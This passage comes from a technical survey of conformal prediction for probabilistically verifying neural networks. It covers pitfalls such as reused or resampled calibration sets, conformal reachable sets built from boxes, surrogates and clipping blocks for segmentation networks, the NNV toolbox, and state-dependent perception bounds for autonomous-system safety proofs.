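If a developer trains the network on the calibration inputs, those inputs will tend to score lower than new ones. Choosing between finished networks has a similar effect. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps whichever of two pretrained models has the smaller error on the calibration set. This favours a model whose error happened to be low on that set, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

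*Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (2025) corrects for such choices by using a selection rule that depends only weakly on the data. Each candidate must then have a miscoverage of (δ − τ)e^{−η} instead of δ, where η and τ measure the dependence. For example, if η = 0.5 and τ = 0.01, a δ of 0.05 becomes 0.024. If the analyst has a sampler, it is simpler to choose on one batch and calibrate on another.

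Applying the reported threshold to fresh inputs can reveal reuse. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that, when scores have no ties, the number of new scores a threshold covers follows a Beta-binomial distribution that does not depend on the network. For K = 1,000 and rank 966, about 35 of 1,000 fresh scores should exceed C, with a standard deviation of 8, so chance would not plausibly explain 80.

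#### Resampling until the network passes

The network with a 10% violation rate passes a batch of nineteen with probability 13.5%, but it passes at least one of ten such batches with probability 77%. Publishing the random seed lets others reproduce the passing batch, but it doesn't reveal which seeds were tried before it. Extending a batch until the network passes is the same error as drawing new batches until one passes.

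The problem is visible if the analyst keeps the discarded batches, because the ten batches together contain about 19 violations in 190 samples. An outsider can also find it by drawing new batches, since this network will not pass most of them.

#### Many properties or many inputs at one level

Suppose an analyst certifies 100 properties, each with its own batch, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.01. If every property's true violation rate is exactly at the limit δ, the chance of at least one wrong pass is about 63%. Dividing β by 100 lowers that chance to at most 1% and raises the minimum batch only from 90 samples to 180.

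This makes all 100 certificates correct with 99% confidence, but it does not establish that a new input satisfies all 100 properties with probability 95%. Establishing that with the union bound also requires dividing δ by 100, which raises the minimum batch to about 18,400 samples. If the properties share an input distribution, using the maximum of their scores, as in the nine digit comparisons, requires only 90 samples.

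Hashemi and colleagues give this as the reason pixel-by-pixel certificates do not scale to segmentation. Their street images from the CamVid dataset have 691,200 pixels each. If each pixel has a failure probability of 0.001, the union bound on the probability that at least one pixel fails is about 691, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Many inputs create the same difficulty as many properties. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that m new inputs all fall within the threshold with probability at least (1 − δ)^m, and that this bound cannot be raised much when the calibration set is large. At δ = 0.0001, a camera supplying 10,000 independent images a day could produce at least one that exceeds the threshold on 63% of days.

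#### Dependent samples

Suppose 10% of a vehicle's drives take place in conditions where the network fails on every frame, and it never fails on the other drives. If an analyst tests 1,000 frames from a single drive, the network will pass 90% of the time. If the analyst tests one frame from each of 1,000 drives, it will almost never pass. The frames from one drive carry about as much information about the conditions as a single frame.

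A sampler can also produce dependent inputs by accident. If ten parallel workers start from the same seed, a batch of 1,000 contains only 100 distinct inputs, each repeated ten times. A network at the 5% limit then passes with probability 26%, instead of 0.9%. Exact repetitions among scores that should be continuous reveal the fault. In recorded data, violations that cluster by drive, day or camera are a sign of dependence.

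#### One image and all images

A robustness certificate for an image of a 7 covers random alterations of that image, but gives no guarantee for another 7 or even a new photograph of the same digit. Hashemi and colleagues issue a separate certificate for each of 200 test images, then average the share of robust pixels. For most of their networks, each certificate has 99.7% confidence, so the union bound gives only about 40% confidence that all 200 are correct. Raising this joint confidence to 99% would take about 12,500 samples per image instead of 8,000.

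To make a claim about new images, the analyst can draw an image and an alteration together and treat the pair as one sample. A pass at δ = 0.05 then limits the share of violating pairs to 5%, but 5% of the images might still fail under every alteration. If the claim has to hold for each digit class, Angelopoulos and colleagues' remedy is to compute a separate threshold for each class from that class's samples alone. The failure rate can still vary between images in the same class.

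### Two empirical checks

Lindemann and colleagues recommend two simulations to check that a conformal procedure behaves as the theory predicts. The first repeats the coverage test from their robot examples N times. If the scores are continuous, the share of new scores at or below C should approach ℓ/(K + 1) as N grows.

The number of repetitions N has to be large to catch small mistakes. With K = 100 and δ = 0.05, an analyst who writes K instead of K + 1 in the rank formula gets rank 95 instead of 96, and the coverage drops from 95.05% to 94.06%. With 500 repetitions, the standard error is about one percentage point, so the mistake could easily go unnoticed. With 50,000 repetitions, the standard error is 0.1 points. The analyst can run this check on uniform random numbers instead of network outputs, because the coverage is the same for every continuous score distribution.

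The second check is the histogram of conditional coverage, estimated from J fresh inputs for each threshold. Because J is finite, the histogram follows the Beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than the Beta distribution, as *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* also explains. For K = 1,000, rank 951 and J = 500, the standard deviation is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for the Beta distribution. An analyst who compared the histogram with the Beta distribution might look for a bug in correct code.

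Angelopoulos and Bates advise simulating the expected average coverage and suspecting an implementation error if the observed average does not match. The spread of coverage is also informative. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* measures departures from independent sampling by how far the actual coverage distribution deviates from the Beta distribution.

Both checks use new calibration sets, so they test the code and the sampler but not the batch behind a particular certificate. They cannot detect reused samples or discarded batches. With recorded data, they can also miss dependence between frames. If the analyst splits the frames at random, frames from the same drive end up in both the calibration and test sets, and the measured coverage comes out right even if coverage would be poor on a new drive. Assigning each drive to a single set avoids this.

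### What a report must state

- The network version, the property, the input set X and the distribution D, including which image or images the certificate covers.
- The score, and whether a positive value proves a violation.
- K, ℓ and δ, with β if the guarantee is two-level.
- The threshold C, the verdict and the number of violations in the batch, with the violating inputs attached.
- The number of batches, networks, scores and properties tried, including those the analyst discarded.
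- How the analyst kept the calibration samples independent of one another and separate from training and selection.
- The number of scores above C in a fresh batch, if the analyst drew one.

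## Bounding all outputs at once

A property score tests only one property. An analyst with many properties to check can instead compute a probabilistic reachable set S, which contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ when x comes from D. If S lies inside Y, a new output has the property with probability at least 1 − δ. If S lies entirely outside Y, a new output violates the property with at least that probability. If S crosses the boundary of Y, the check is inconclusive.

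The same set S can be used to check any number of properties. Every property that passes holds whenever the new output falls in S, so they all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, and the analyst does not have to divide δ among them. The analyst can also choose the properties after seeing S, whereas choosing a property score after seeing the calibration scores invalidates the guarantee. But S has to contain nearly all outputs, including variation irrelevant to a given property, so a check against S can be undecided where a score designed for that property would pass.

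### Constructing a box

The simplest such set is a box, with one interval for each output. *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Sasaki et al., NeurIPS 2025) starts from boxes. For a network with n outputs f₁, …, fₙ, the construction uses a batch of training samples to set the box's proportions and a separate batch of calibration samples to set its size.

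1. Draw t training inputs from X and run the network on them. The centre c_k is the average of output k.
2. The scale τ_k is the largest distance |f_k(x) − c_k| among the training samples.
3. Draw K calibration inputs from D and score each by its maximum scaled deviation,

   R(x) = max over k of |f_k(x) − c_k| / τ_k.

4. Sort the scores and take the ℓ-th smallest as the threshold C.
5. Give output k the interval from c_k − τ_k C to c_k + τ_k C.

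Suppose a network has two outputs with centres 2 and 10 and scales 0.5 and 4. A calibration output of (2.3, 13) has scaled deviations of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and 3/4 = 0.75, and its score is the larger of these, 0.75. If C = 1.1, the intervals run from 1.45 to 2.55 and from 5.6 to 14.4. To check a linear condition such as y₁ + y₂ ≤ 18, the analyst only needs the corner of the box with the largest sum. That sum is 2.55 + 14.4 = 16.95, so the condition holds throughout the box.

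A new score is at or below C exactly when all n outputs lie in their intervals, so the conformal guarantee for the score, whether marginal or two-level, also holds for the whole box. As with the nine digit comparisons, using the maximum as a single score makes the union bound unnecessary. For example, Hashemi and colleagues list 8,294,400 outputs for their segmentation network trained on the CamVid street images. With separate intervals and a total miscoverage of 0.001 divided among them, even the marginal guarantee would require about 8.3 billion calibration samples, compared with 999 for the maximum score.

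The guarantee holds for any centres and scales, provided the calibration samples aren't used to choose them. The training inputs therefore don't have to come from D and could include the results of a gradient attack. Poorly chosen centres and scales only make the box larger. For instance, in the appendix of their later paper, Hashemi and colleagues call c the average of the training outputs but give a formula that doesn't divide by t. A program that used this formula would still produce a valid box, but usually one far too large to be useful.

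An output that is constant on the training samples, such as a ReLU output that is always 0, has a scale of 0, which leaves the score undefined. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by imposing a minimum scale of 10⁻⁵ times the average deviation, taken over all outputs and training samples. Suppose that average is 1, and the output that was constant in training moves by 0.01 on 1% of inputs. Those inputs then have scores of at least 0.01/10⁻⁵ = 1,000. At δ = 0.001, C will almost certainly be at least 1,000, which makes every interval in the box at least 1,000 times as wide as the spread seen in training. A higher minimum scale prevents this.

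### Why boxes become loose

The same effect occurs in any large network, though it is weaker. One threshold multiplies all the scales, so the output that goes furthest outside its training range sets the width of every other interval. The more outputs there are, the further outside its range that output tends to be. If the outputs are independent and normal, a box with 99.9% coverage extends 3.3 standard deviations either side of the centre for one output and 6.4 for 8,294,400 outputs, which makes the interval about twice as wide. With exponential tails, which allow more extreme values, the same increase in outputs makes it 3.3 times as wide.

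Boxes also don't capture relationships between outputs. Suppose that under random alterations, the digit classifier's output for 7 varies between 5 and 9, while its output for 1 is always exactly 3 lower and so varies between 2 and 6. The output for 7 is always higher than the output for 1, but the box contains every combination of values from its intervals, including 5 for the 7 and 6 for the 1, so the check is undecided. The label score from earlier sections would be −3 on every sample and would pass.

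Hashemi and colleagues also blame the shape of the box, but their second reason is less convincing. They argue that conformal prediction becomes conservative in high dimension because it has to be valid for every output distribution compatible with the calibration scores, and there are many more of these in high dimension. However, when the scores are continuous, the coverage of the threshold follows the same Beta distribution regardless of the number of outputs or their distribution. Adding outputs therefore makes the box bigger without making its coverage excessive.

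### A surrogate and a box for its errors

The main idea of the NeurIPS paper is to use a surrogate g, a simpler function that approximates the network, and apply conformal prediction only to the error of the approximation. Let G be a set that contains g(x) for every x in X, which a deterministic verifier can compute if g is simple enough. The residual is q(x) = f(x) − g(x). The analyst builds a conformal box B for the residual by the same five steps, with q in place of f. The probabilistic reachable set for the network is then

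S = G ⊕ B,

where ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, the set of all points obtained by adding a point of B to a point of G.

The proof that the guarantee carries over takes two lines:

- Since g(x) ∈ G for every x ∈ X, whenever q(x) ∈ B we have f(x) = g(x) + q(x) ∈ G ⊕ B.
- Hence Prob(f(x) ∈ G ⊕ B) ≥ Prob(q(x) ∈ B).

For the marginal guarantee, the right-hand side is at least 1 − δ. For the two-level guarantee, the same bound holds with probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set. The analyst must fix the surrogate, like any score, before looking at the calibration samples.

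In the digit example, a surrogate could model the two outputs together as (5 + s, 2 + s), with s between 0 and 4, so G is a line segment. If each output's residual stays within 0.1, adding the residuals to G gives a narrow strip around that segment. Throughout the strip, the output for 7 exceeds the other by at least 2.8, so the check that was undecided with a box now passes.

A surrogate does not always help. If g is constant, G is a single point and S is the plain box of the previous construction. With only one output, both constructions give an interval, and the sum can be wider than the plain interval. For example, if f and g both range from −1 to 1 and the residual reaches 0.3 in either direction, the sum runs from −1.3 to 1.3.

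#### Training the surrogate

A segmentation network has far too many outputs for a small surrogate to predict directly. Hashemi and colleagues first simplify the input side. Their perturbations are combinations of r fixed noise patterns, so the surrogate receives the r coefficients instead of a whole image. In the NNV documentation, VeriVITAL sets out the rest of the method in detail:

1. Run the network on sampled perturbations and find the N directions in output space that capture most of the variation among the outputs, with N far smaller than n.
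2. Train a small ReLU network g₂ to predict, from the r coefficients, the position of the output along these N directions.
3. Compute the reachable set of g₂ with star sets, a deterministic technique for tracking a set of values through the layers of a network.
4. Map the result back to the full output space. If A is the matrix whose N columns are the directions, the surrogate is g = A · g₂.
5. Build the conformal box for the residual f − g on fresh calibration samples and add it.

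Step 1 is principal component analysis. The textbook version uses a matrix with an entry for every pair of outputs, or about 7 × 10¹³ entries for CamVid, so Hashemi and colleagues find the directions one at a time instead. They use gradient ascent to find the unit vector a that maximises the average of (a · z)² over the sampled outputs z, subtract each output's component along a, and repeat. The published algorithm does not subtract the mean output first, so the first direction will often point roughly towards the mean. This helps because the surrogate has no constant term and would otherwise leave the mean in the residual.

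The residual includes the prediction errors of g₂ and any part of an output that lies outside the N directions. Both widen the box B but do not affect its validity.

#### Where the trained surrogate fails

Hashemi and colleagues list the weaknesses of this method in the later paper. An inaccurate surrogate leaves large residuals. As r grows, g₂ gets more inputs and becomes harder to train, and the star-set computation takes too long or runs out of memory. NNV's analysis also requires an input set with flat faces. It therefore can't handle perturbations bounded in the ℓ₂ norm (the square root of the sum of squared changes), which fill a ball, but it can handle ℓ∞ perturbations, which limit each change separately and so form a box.

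Even a perfect surrogate would give a wide set when many inputs vary, because G covers every input in X, not just the likely ones. For example, a surrogate can compute the sum of 784 inputs exactly. The residual is then zero and G is the interval from −784 to 784, whereas a conformal bound on the output itself would be about 60 at δ = 0.0001. But the wider interval has the advantage of containing the outputs an attacker could reach. In general, with a trained surrogate, only the residual depends on random sampling.

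### The clipping block

In *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, Hashemi and colleagues replace the trained surrogate with a geometric operation they call a clipping block. It starts from t sampled outputs, which principal component analysis reduces, as before, to points v₁, …, v_t with N coordinates each. The convex hull H of these points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

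For a new input, the method runs the network itself, computes the short description v = Aᵀf(x), and moves v to the nearest point of the hull. If v is already in the hull, it stays where it is. With distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, finding the nearest point is a linear program:

minimise s over s and α₁, …, α_t,
subject to |v(i) − Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ(i)| ≤ s for i = 1, …, N, with αⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αⱼ = 1.

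Calling the resulting point CLP(v), the surrogate is

g(x) = A · CLP(Aᵀf(x)).

The proof requires only a known set that contains g(x) for every x. The function g therefore doesn't have to be simple, and here it is slower than f because it runs the network itself. A clipped point always lies in the hull, so the set G is the hull mapped back to the output space by A. The analyst then calibrates the residual f − g and adds its box as before.

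This avoids the failures of the trained surrogate. There is no second network to train and no star-set analysis to run out of memory. The linear program has t + 1 variables and 2N inequalities for the distances regardless of how many pixels vary, so its size doesn't depend on the number of coefficients r. The method only needs to sample perturbations and doesn't have to describe them to a verifier, so they can come from an ℓ₂ ball and affect the whole image. Hashemi and colleagues report that the earlier method failed on the larger perturbations in their new experiments because of run time and memory errors in NNV.

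Principal component analysis is still essential. The hull of 4,000 sampled points has at most 3,999 dimensions, so in a space of 8,294,400 dimensions, a new output will almost never lie in it. After reduction to a small number of dimensions, the hull is more likely to contain a new output. Projecting onto the hull in the full space would also be too slow.

The scales for the residual box should come from different samples than the hull. A point used to build the hull lies in the hull, so clipping leaves it unchanged and its residual comes only from dimension reduction. Scales based on such points would be too small. In an experiment with two outputs and no dimension reduction, Hashemi and colleagues built the hull from 4,000 samples and drew another 10,000 for the scales.

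The clipping block lacks the partial protection against attackers that a trained surrogate provides. For the sum of 784 inputs, the hull of 4,000 random outputs would run from about −58 to 58, compared with −784 to 784 for the exact trained surrogate. The clipping block's bounds are therefore tighter partly because they leave out inputs that random sampling misses. This is consistent with a guarantee that refers only to D, but the two methods may not tolerate the same attacks.

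### Classifying pixels

Hashemi and colleagues classify each pixel by comparing the ranges of its class logits, which they take from S. They call a pixel robust if no perturbation changes its label, non-robust if every perturbation does, and unknown otherwise.

Suppose a pixel is labeled "sky" in the original image, and the set S gives a range of 4.1 to 5.0 for the sky logit and at most 3.8 for every other class. The pixel then counts as robust. If the range for "tree" were 5.2 to 6.0 instead, the pixel would count as non-robust. If it were 3.5 to 4.4, it would overlap the range for sky, and the pixel would count as unknown. The robustness value of an image is the percentage of its pixels that are robust.

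If the perturbation set contains the original image, no pixel can be non-robust under the definition, because the original image leaves every label unchanged. The non-robust category makes sense when every perturbation alters the image, for example by darkening certain pixels by at least a minimum amount.

Comparing the logits' ranges discards the shape that the surrogate was meant to preserve. In the digit example, the strip on which 7 always leads by at least 2.8 gives a range of 4.9 to 9.1 for the 7 and 1.9 to 6.1 for the 1. These overlap, so a pixel with the same logits would be marked unknown. The analyst could instead bound the difference between the two logits directly. With the clipping block this takes little computation, because the smallest difference on a convex hull occurs at one of the points that define it. The analyst finds the smallest difference among the t reduced sample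 outputs and subtracts the most that the residual box could lower it. In the example this gives 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, so the pixel is robust.

The guarantee covers all the classified pixels of one image together. With δ = 0.001 and 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of random perturbations leave the label of every robust pixel unchanged and change the label of every non-robust pixel. The guarantee does not cover unknown pixels. It also does not limit the size of the error in the remaining 0.1% of cases, where a single pixel might change or the network might miss an entire pedestrian.

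Hashemi and colleagues express the guarantee as the probability that the computed robustness value is valid. That value describes only random perturbations, although the definition of a robust pixel covers every perturbation.

### Experiments

#### A small output and a deep network

Hashemi and colleagues compare the plain box with the clipping block on a toy network with 784 inputs, two outputs and 60 hidden layers of 100 ReLU units each. The inputs are drawn uniformly from [0, 1]⁷⁸⁴. Both methods use 200,000 calibration samples, rank 199,998 and δ = 0.0001, which gives a confidence above 0.999999. The box uses 10,000 training samples to set its centre and scales.

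They then ran the network on a million new inputs. Of the outputs, 13 fell outside the box and 12 fell outside the clipped set. The guarantee allows up to 100 per million, but a threshold at this rank leaves an average of 3/200,001 of new scores uncovered, or about 15 per million, so both results are close to what the theory predicts. The two sets have practically the same coverage, but a plot in the paper shows that the clipped set fits the outputs more closely.

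#### Segmentation networks

The larger experiments use four datasets: chest X-rays (Lung Segmentation), retinal scans (OCTA-500) and street images (CamVid and Cityscapes). In all of these experiments, the threshold is the second-largest calibration score.

| Dataset | Network parameters | Outputs | K | δ | Method | Average run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung Segmentation | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 0.001 | clipping block | 5.6 min |
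| OCTA-500 | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 0.001 | clipping block | 9.8 min |
| CamVid | 12.5 million | 8,294,400 | 8,000 | 0.001 | clipping block | 18.3 min |
| Cityscapes | 65.9 million | 2,490,368 | 921 | 0.01 | plain box | 3.5 min |

The machine had 48 GB of GPU memory, 512 GB of main memory and 112 CPUs. Run time depends mainly on K and the time per forward pass, and only slightly on the size or dimension of the perturbation. Cityscapes took less time because it used a small calibration set and the simpler method. Hashemi and colleagues also tried two deterministic tools on the other three networks, α,β-CROWN and NNV's own reachability analysis, but both ran out of memory.

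They tested two kinds of perturbation on these three networks and plotted the average robustness value over 200 test images. One changes the whole image, within an ℓ₂ ball for CamVid and Lung Segmentation and an ℓ∞ box for OCTA-500. The other darkens randomly chosen pixels whose intensity is above 150/255 in every channel. Each coefficient controls one colour channel of one pixel and ranges from partial darkening to complete black. In the largest CamVid example, 41,472 pixels (6% of the image) vary, which requires 124,416 coefficients.

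The distribution matters a lot at this dimension. If the coefficients are independent and uniform, the average of 124,416 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.08% of its range. The sampled images are therefore all darkened by nearly the same amount overall, and a pixel can count as robust even if darkening everything as much as possible would change its label.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how loose the bounds were for one CamVid image with this perturbation at a magnitude of 5/255. They ran the network on a million random perturbations and recorded the lowest and highest value of each output. The total width of these sampled ranges was 53% of the total width of the computed ranges.

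About three in a million outputs fell outside the computed ranges, compared with the 1,000 that δ allows. The choice of rank explains only part of this gap. Using the second-largest of 8,000 scores leaves 250 per million uncovered on average, and the chance of a calibration set that leaves only three is well below one in a thousand. The rest of the gap must come from the Minkowski sum and the conversion to ranges. An output can lie in S even if its residual lies outside B, because another point of G may be closer to it. Replacing S with a range for each output also adds combinations of values that are not in S. The clipping block reduces the looseness of boxes, but these results suggest that much of it remains.

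#### Cityscapes

Hashemi and colleagues report exact shares of certified pixels for the Cityscapes experiment. The input images are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, but the network labels a coarser grid of 256 by 512, or 131,072 pixels. They used the plain box because the surrogate gave roughly equivalent results and took longer. They drew perturbations uniformly from ℓ₂ balls of six sizes, taken from work on randomized smoothing, and averaged the results over 200 images.

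| ℓ₂ radius | Unknown pixels | Number per image | Typical change per colour value, in 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1686 | 0.0642% | 84 | 0.017 |
| 0.2226 | 0.0676% | 89 | 0.023 |
| 0.3372 | 0.0705% | 92 | 0.034 |
| 0.4112 | 0.0727% | 95 | 0.042 |
| 0.5428 | 0.0732% | 96 | 0.055 |
| 0.8224 | 0.0758% | 99 | 0.084 |

The method certifies more than 99.9% of pixels at every radius, but the perturbations are small, as the last column shows (assuming brightness runs from 0 to 1). The ℓ₂ norm adds up the squared changes of all 6,291,456 colour values in the image, and a random perturbation is spread across all of them. Even at the largest radius, the typical change is 0.084 of the step between adjacent brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the perturbed image in that format would usually round the whole perturbation away.

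An attacker with the same budget could use all of it to change one colour value by 210 steps out of 255, which uniform sampling almost never does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of robustness, though it does show that the box can be tight enough to be useful with 2.5 million outputs. The number of unknown pixels also barely changes as the radius grows almost fivefold. These pixels probably lie on the boundaries between objects, where the network scores two classes almost equally on the original image.

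Hashemi and colleagues suggest that robust conformal inference could extend their method to the worst case with modest trade-offs, but the corrections for distribution shift described earlier do not protect against an attacker.

### The NNV module

NNV is a verification toolbox for MATLAB. According to VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, version 3.0 appeared at the Formal Methods conference in 2026 and added a conformal verification module for problems where worst-case analysis is intractable. The user specifies the perturbations, the sampling distribution and the miscoverage, and the module returns a probabilistic set of outputs. VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation* recommends the module for networks as large as those trained on full CamVid scenes, where even a faster, less precise version of NNV's reachability analysis may be intractable.

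The module trains its surrogates in Python and runs everything else from MATLAB. VeriVITAL's *Conformal Prediction Setup* describes three main functions. `CP_specification` computes the sample sizes from the required coverage and confidence, `Prob_reach` trains the surrogate and builds the probabilistic reachable set, and `verify_robustness_cp` uses both to check a classifier's robustness. Coverage and confidence both default to 0.99 (δ = β = 0.01), which requires at least 459 calibration samples.

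The user chooses between a linear surrogate and a ReLU surrogate. VeriVITAL recommends the linear one, which is simpler and faster to train, for networks that behave almost linearly over the perturbation set, and the ReLU one for highly nonlinear networks. A linear surrogate also makes the deterministic step easy. If an output of the surrogate is b + w₁λ₁ + … + w_rλ_r, with each coefficient λᵢ between −1 and 1, its exact range is b ± Σ|wᵢ|. The clipping block is not among the options on this page, but Hashemi and colleagues have published their code for it separately.

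The code example on the same page sets the coverage, the confidence and the training options, but not the sampling distribution. An analyst who copies it should check the source code to see which distribution the sampler uses.

VeriVITAL states four limits of the method:

- It needs a sampling distribution, unlike a worst-case method.
- It has to recompute the calibration set for every test point.
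- The surrogate adds run time for dimension reduction, training and reachability analysis.
- For very high perturbation dimensions, the method reverts to the plain box.

Recalibration takes the most computing time of these in practice, because each new image also needs its own centre, scales and surrogate. At 18.3 minutes per image, one perturbation setting for the 200 CamVid test images takes about 61 hours on the machine described above. This is acceptable for evaluating a network before deployment, but too slow for a vehicle to certify camera images as they arrive.

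## Using a conformal bound inside the proof of a larger system

A network that reads a car's camera is part of a loop, because its output affects what the camera sees next. A deterministic tool cannot analyse the whole loop, because nobody can write down exactly how a camera turns a position into 240,000 pixels. But the car's physics and its controller are often simple enough to analyse. Researchers therefore usually put a conformal bound on the network's error, then prove the rest of the system safe for every error within that bound.

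### From an error bound to a safety claim

Let s_t be the car's state at time step t, and let p_t be its position. The network f receives the camera image x_t and estimates the position with an error e_t. A controller π turns the estimate into an action u_t, and the known dynamics F give the next state:

f(x_t) = p_t + e_t, u_t = π(f(x_t)), s_{t+1} = F(s_t, u_t).

The image now affects the system only through e_t. If |e_t| ≤ C at every step from 0 to T, a deterministic reachability tool can compute sets S₁, …, S_T that contain the state at each step, for every permitted starting state and every sequence of errors within the bound.

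The probability carries over to the final claim in one line. The states can leave these sets only in a run where some error exceeds C, so

Prob(s_t ∈ S_t for all t) ≥ Prob(|e_t| ≤ C for all t) ≥ 1 − δ.

If none of the sets touches an obstacle, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a general system of this form. The deterministic step does not add to the failure probability. If two networks each need a bound, their miscoverages add, so bounds with miscoverage 0.03 and 0.02 support a claim that the run is safe with probability at least 0.95.

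The reachability tool allows for the worst possible sequence of errors within the bound, so the claim holds even if errors at successive steps are strongly correlated. But the sets grow quickly, because each error can push the car further in the same direction.

### Errors over a whole run

The bound has to hold at every step of a run. A separate bound for each step at δ = 0.05 is far too weak for this. If the errors were independent, all the bounds in a 90-step run would hold only about 1% of the time.

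The union bound fixes this by giving each step a miscoverage of 0.05/90, but the calibration set then needs at least 1,799 runs. A trajectory-level score needs only 19 runs. One such score is the largest error in each run, used earlier for the Kalman filter. The runs must be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

Using the largest error as the score gives the same bound for every step, even if errors are large only briefly. Cleaveland and co-workers therefore give each step a weight w_t and use the largest value of w_t|e_t| as the score. The bound at step t is then C/w_t, which is tighter where the weight is larger. They choose the weights by optimisation on a separate set of runs.

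### Perception bounds that depend on the state

Waite and colleagues argue that perception error often depends more on where the system is than on how long it has been running. For example, a camera image might blur at high speed, no matter when the system reaches that speed. They divide the state space into M regions and score each run once per region, by its largest error there. Each regional bound has miscoverage δ/M, so by a union bound the total miscoverage is at most δ. With seven regions and δ = 0.05, the calibration set needs at least 139 runs.

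They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a weak car has to roll back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and a second, much smaller network controls the car using that estimate and the exact velocity. The runs last 90 steps, and the tool Verisig computes the reachable sets.

A genetic algorithm chose the regions using 500 runs, and another 1,500 runs set the bounds. The algorithm gave more weight to regions that the car visits often and to errors early in a run, because early errors have more time to grow.

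| Perception bound | Width of the widest reachable set | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 | 9,745 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

The car's positions range from −1.2 to 0.6, so the widest set under the constant bound covers about half of the track. With seven optimised regions, the widest set is about eight times narrower. This takes more computing time because the tool has to split any reachable set that crosses a region boundary and follow each part separately.

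The theorem guarantees only 75% for the sets in this table, not 95%, because the calibration runs start anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45, while the sets cover only starts between −0.51 and −0.49. If 5% of all runs exceed the bound, all of them could start in this middle fifth, and then 25% of the runs from there would exceed it. The 95% guarantee would hold if the calibration runs started only in the narrower range. Waite and colleagues also plot sets for the full range, where the 95% applies, and there the seven-region sets are narrower than the time-based ones at every step.

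A follow-up paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), lets the genetic algorithm divide δ unequally among the regions, which changed the Mountain Car results only slightly. The paper also tunes the time-based method on more runs, which reduced its widest set to 0.177. With seven regions, the widest set was still 0.115, but the computation took 256 hours instead of 48.

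Their other test was a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using laser range measurements. State-dependent bounds helped much less in this test. With nine regions, the reachable sets covered a total area of 2.456 m², compared with 2.469 m² for the best time-based bounds. The proven minimum distance between the car and the walls was 20.95 cm, about 1 cm more than with any time-based bound. With only four regions, this minimum fell to about 16 cm, worse than the time-based results.

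The racing car's controller always steers fully left or fully right. When a reachable set allows both, the tool has to follow two branches, and the number of branches can grow exponentially. Geng and colleagues therefore merge similar branches into one larger set. Lowering the limit on branches from 500 to 100 cut the computation from 336 hours to 109 without changing the proven distance from the walls. A limit of 25 took 49 hours but reduced that distance to 8.99 cm.

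### Replacing an image-based controller

Some controllers map an image directly to an action, so there is no intermediate position estimate to bound. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf et al., 2023) approximates such a controller with several small networks that read the physical state instead of the image. Each one learns to imitate the image-based controller in one part of the state space. Its training also penalises a large Lipschitz constant, because smoother networks are easier to verify.

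A deterministic tool called POLAR computes the reachable sets for the small controllers. A conformal bound then covers the difference between the small controllers and the original, in one of two ways:

- The trajectory method runs both controllers from the same starting state and scores the largest distance between their states at any step. It enlarges the final reachable sets by the threshold.
- The action method scores the largest difference between their actions. It widens the range of possible actions at every step and lets the tool work out the consequences.

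Both scores cover a whole run, so neither method needs a union bound over time. Calibration requires the true state behind each image, which in practice comes from a simulator or a test facility with extra positioning sensors.

Geng and colleagues tested the methods on Mountain Car and two balancing problems. They divided the starting states into regions and calibrated each region on 60 runs at δ = 0.05, so the threshold is the third-largest score. They then checked small cells of starting states and counted a cell as truly safe if all ten simulated runs from it ended in the goal set. The table shows the percentage of truly safe cells that each method verified.

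| System | Regions | Conformal prediction alone | Trajectory method | Action method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 64 | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain Car | 72 | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cartpole | 625 | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The trajectory method verified the most cells on all three systems. The action method has to allow for the worst action error at every step, and these errors accumulate, whereas the trajectory method adds its bound only once. At least 97.9% of the cells that either method verified were truly safe.

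The paper's theorems are stronger than the calibration supports. They state that, with probability at least 0.95, the enlarged sets contain every run of the image-based controller and every starting state declared safe is safe. But the conformal bound covers one randomly chosen starting state, so it supports only the claim that a randomly drawn run stays in the enlarged sets with probability at least 0.95. Suppose 3% of the starting states in a region lead to failure because the small controller imitates the original badly there. The third-largest of 60 scores misses these states whenever at most two of them appear in the sample, which happens about 73% of the time. The method can then declare the whole region safe.

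Even that is only a marginal guarantee. With 60 runs and the third-largest score, about 42% of calibration sets give coverage below 95%, so about 27 of the pendulum's 64 regions would have less coverage than stated. A two-level guarantee with β = 0.01 would need at least 90 runs per region.

### Checking a learned reachable tube

Lin and Bansal use sampling to check a neural network's reachability calculation. The goal is to find the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states that lead to a collision however well the controller acts. The states outside it are safe. Exact methods compute a value for every point on a grid of states, and become impractical beyond about five dimensions. The DeepReach tool instead trains a network to approximate this value function. The network also supplies a controller, which steers towards states with higher values.

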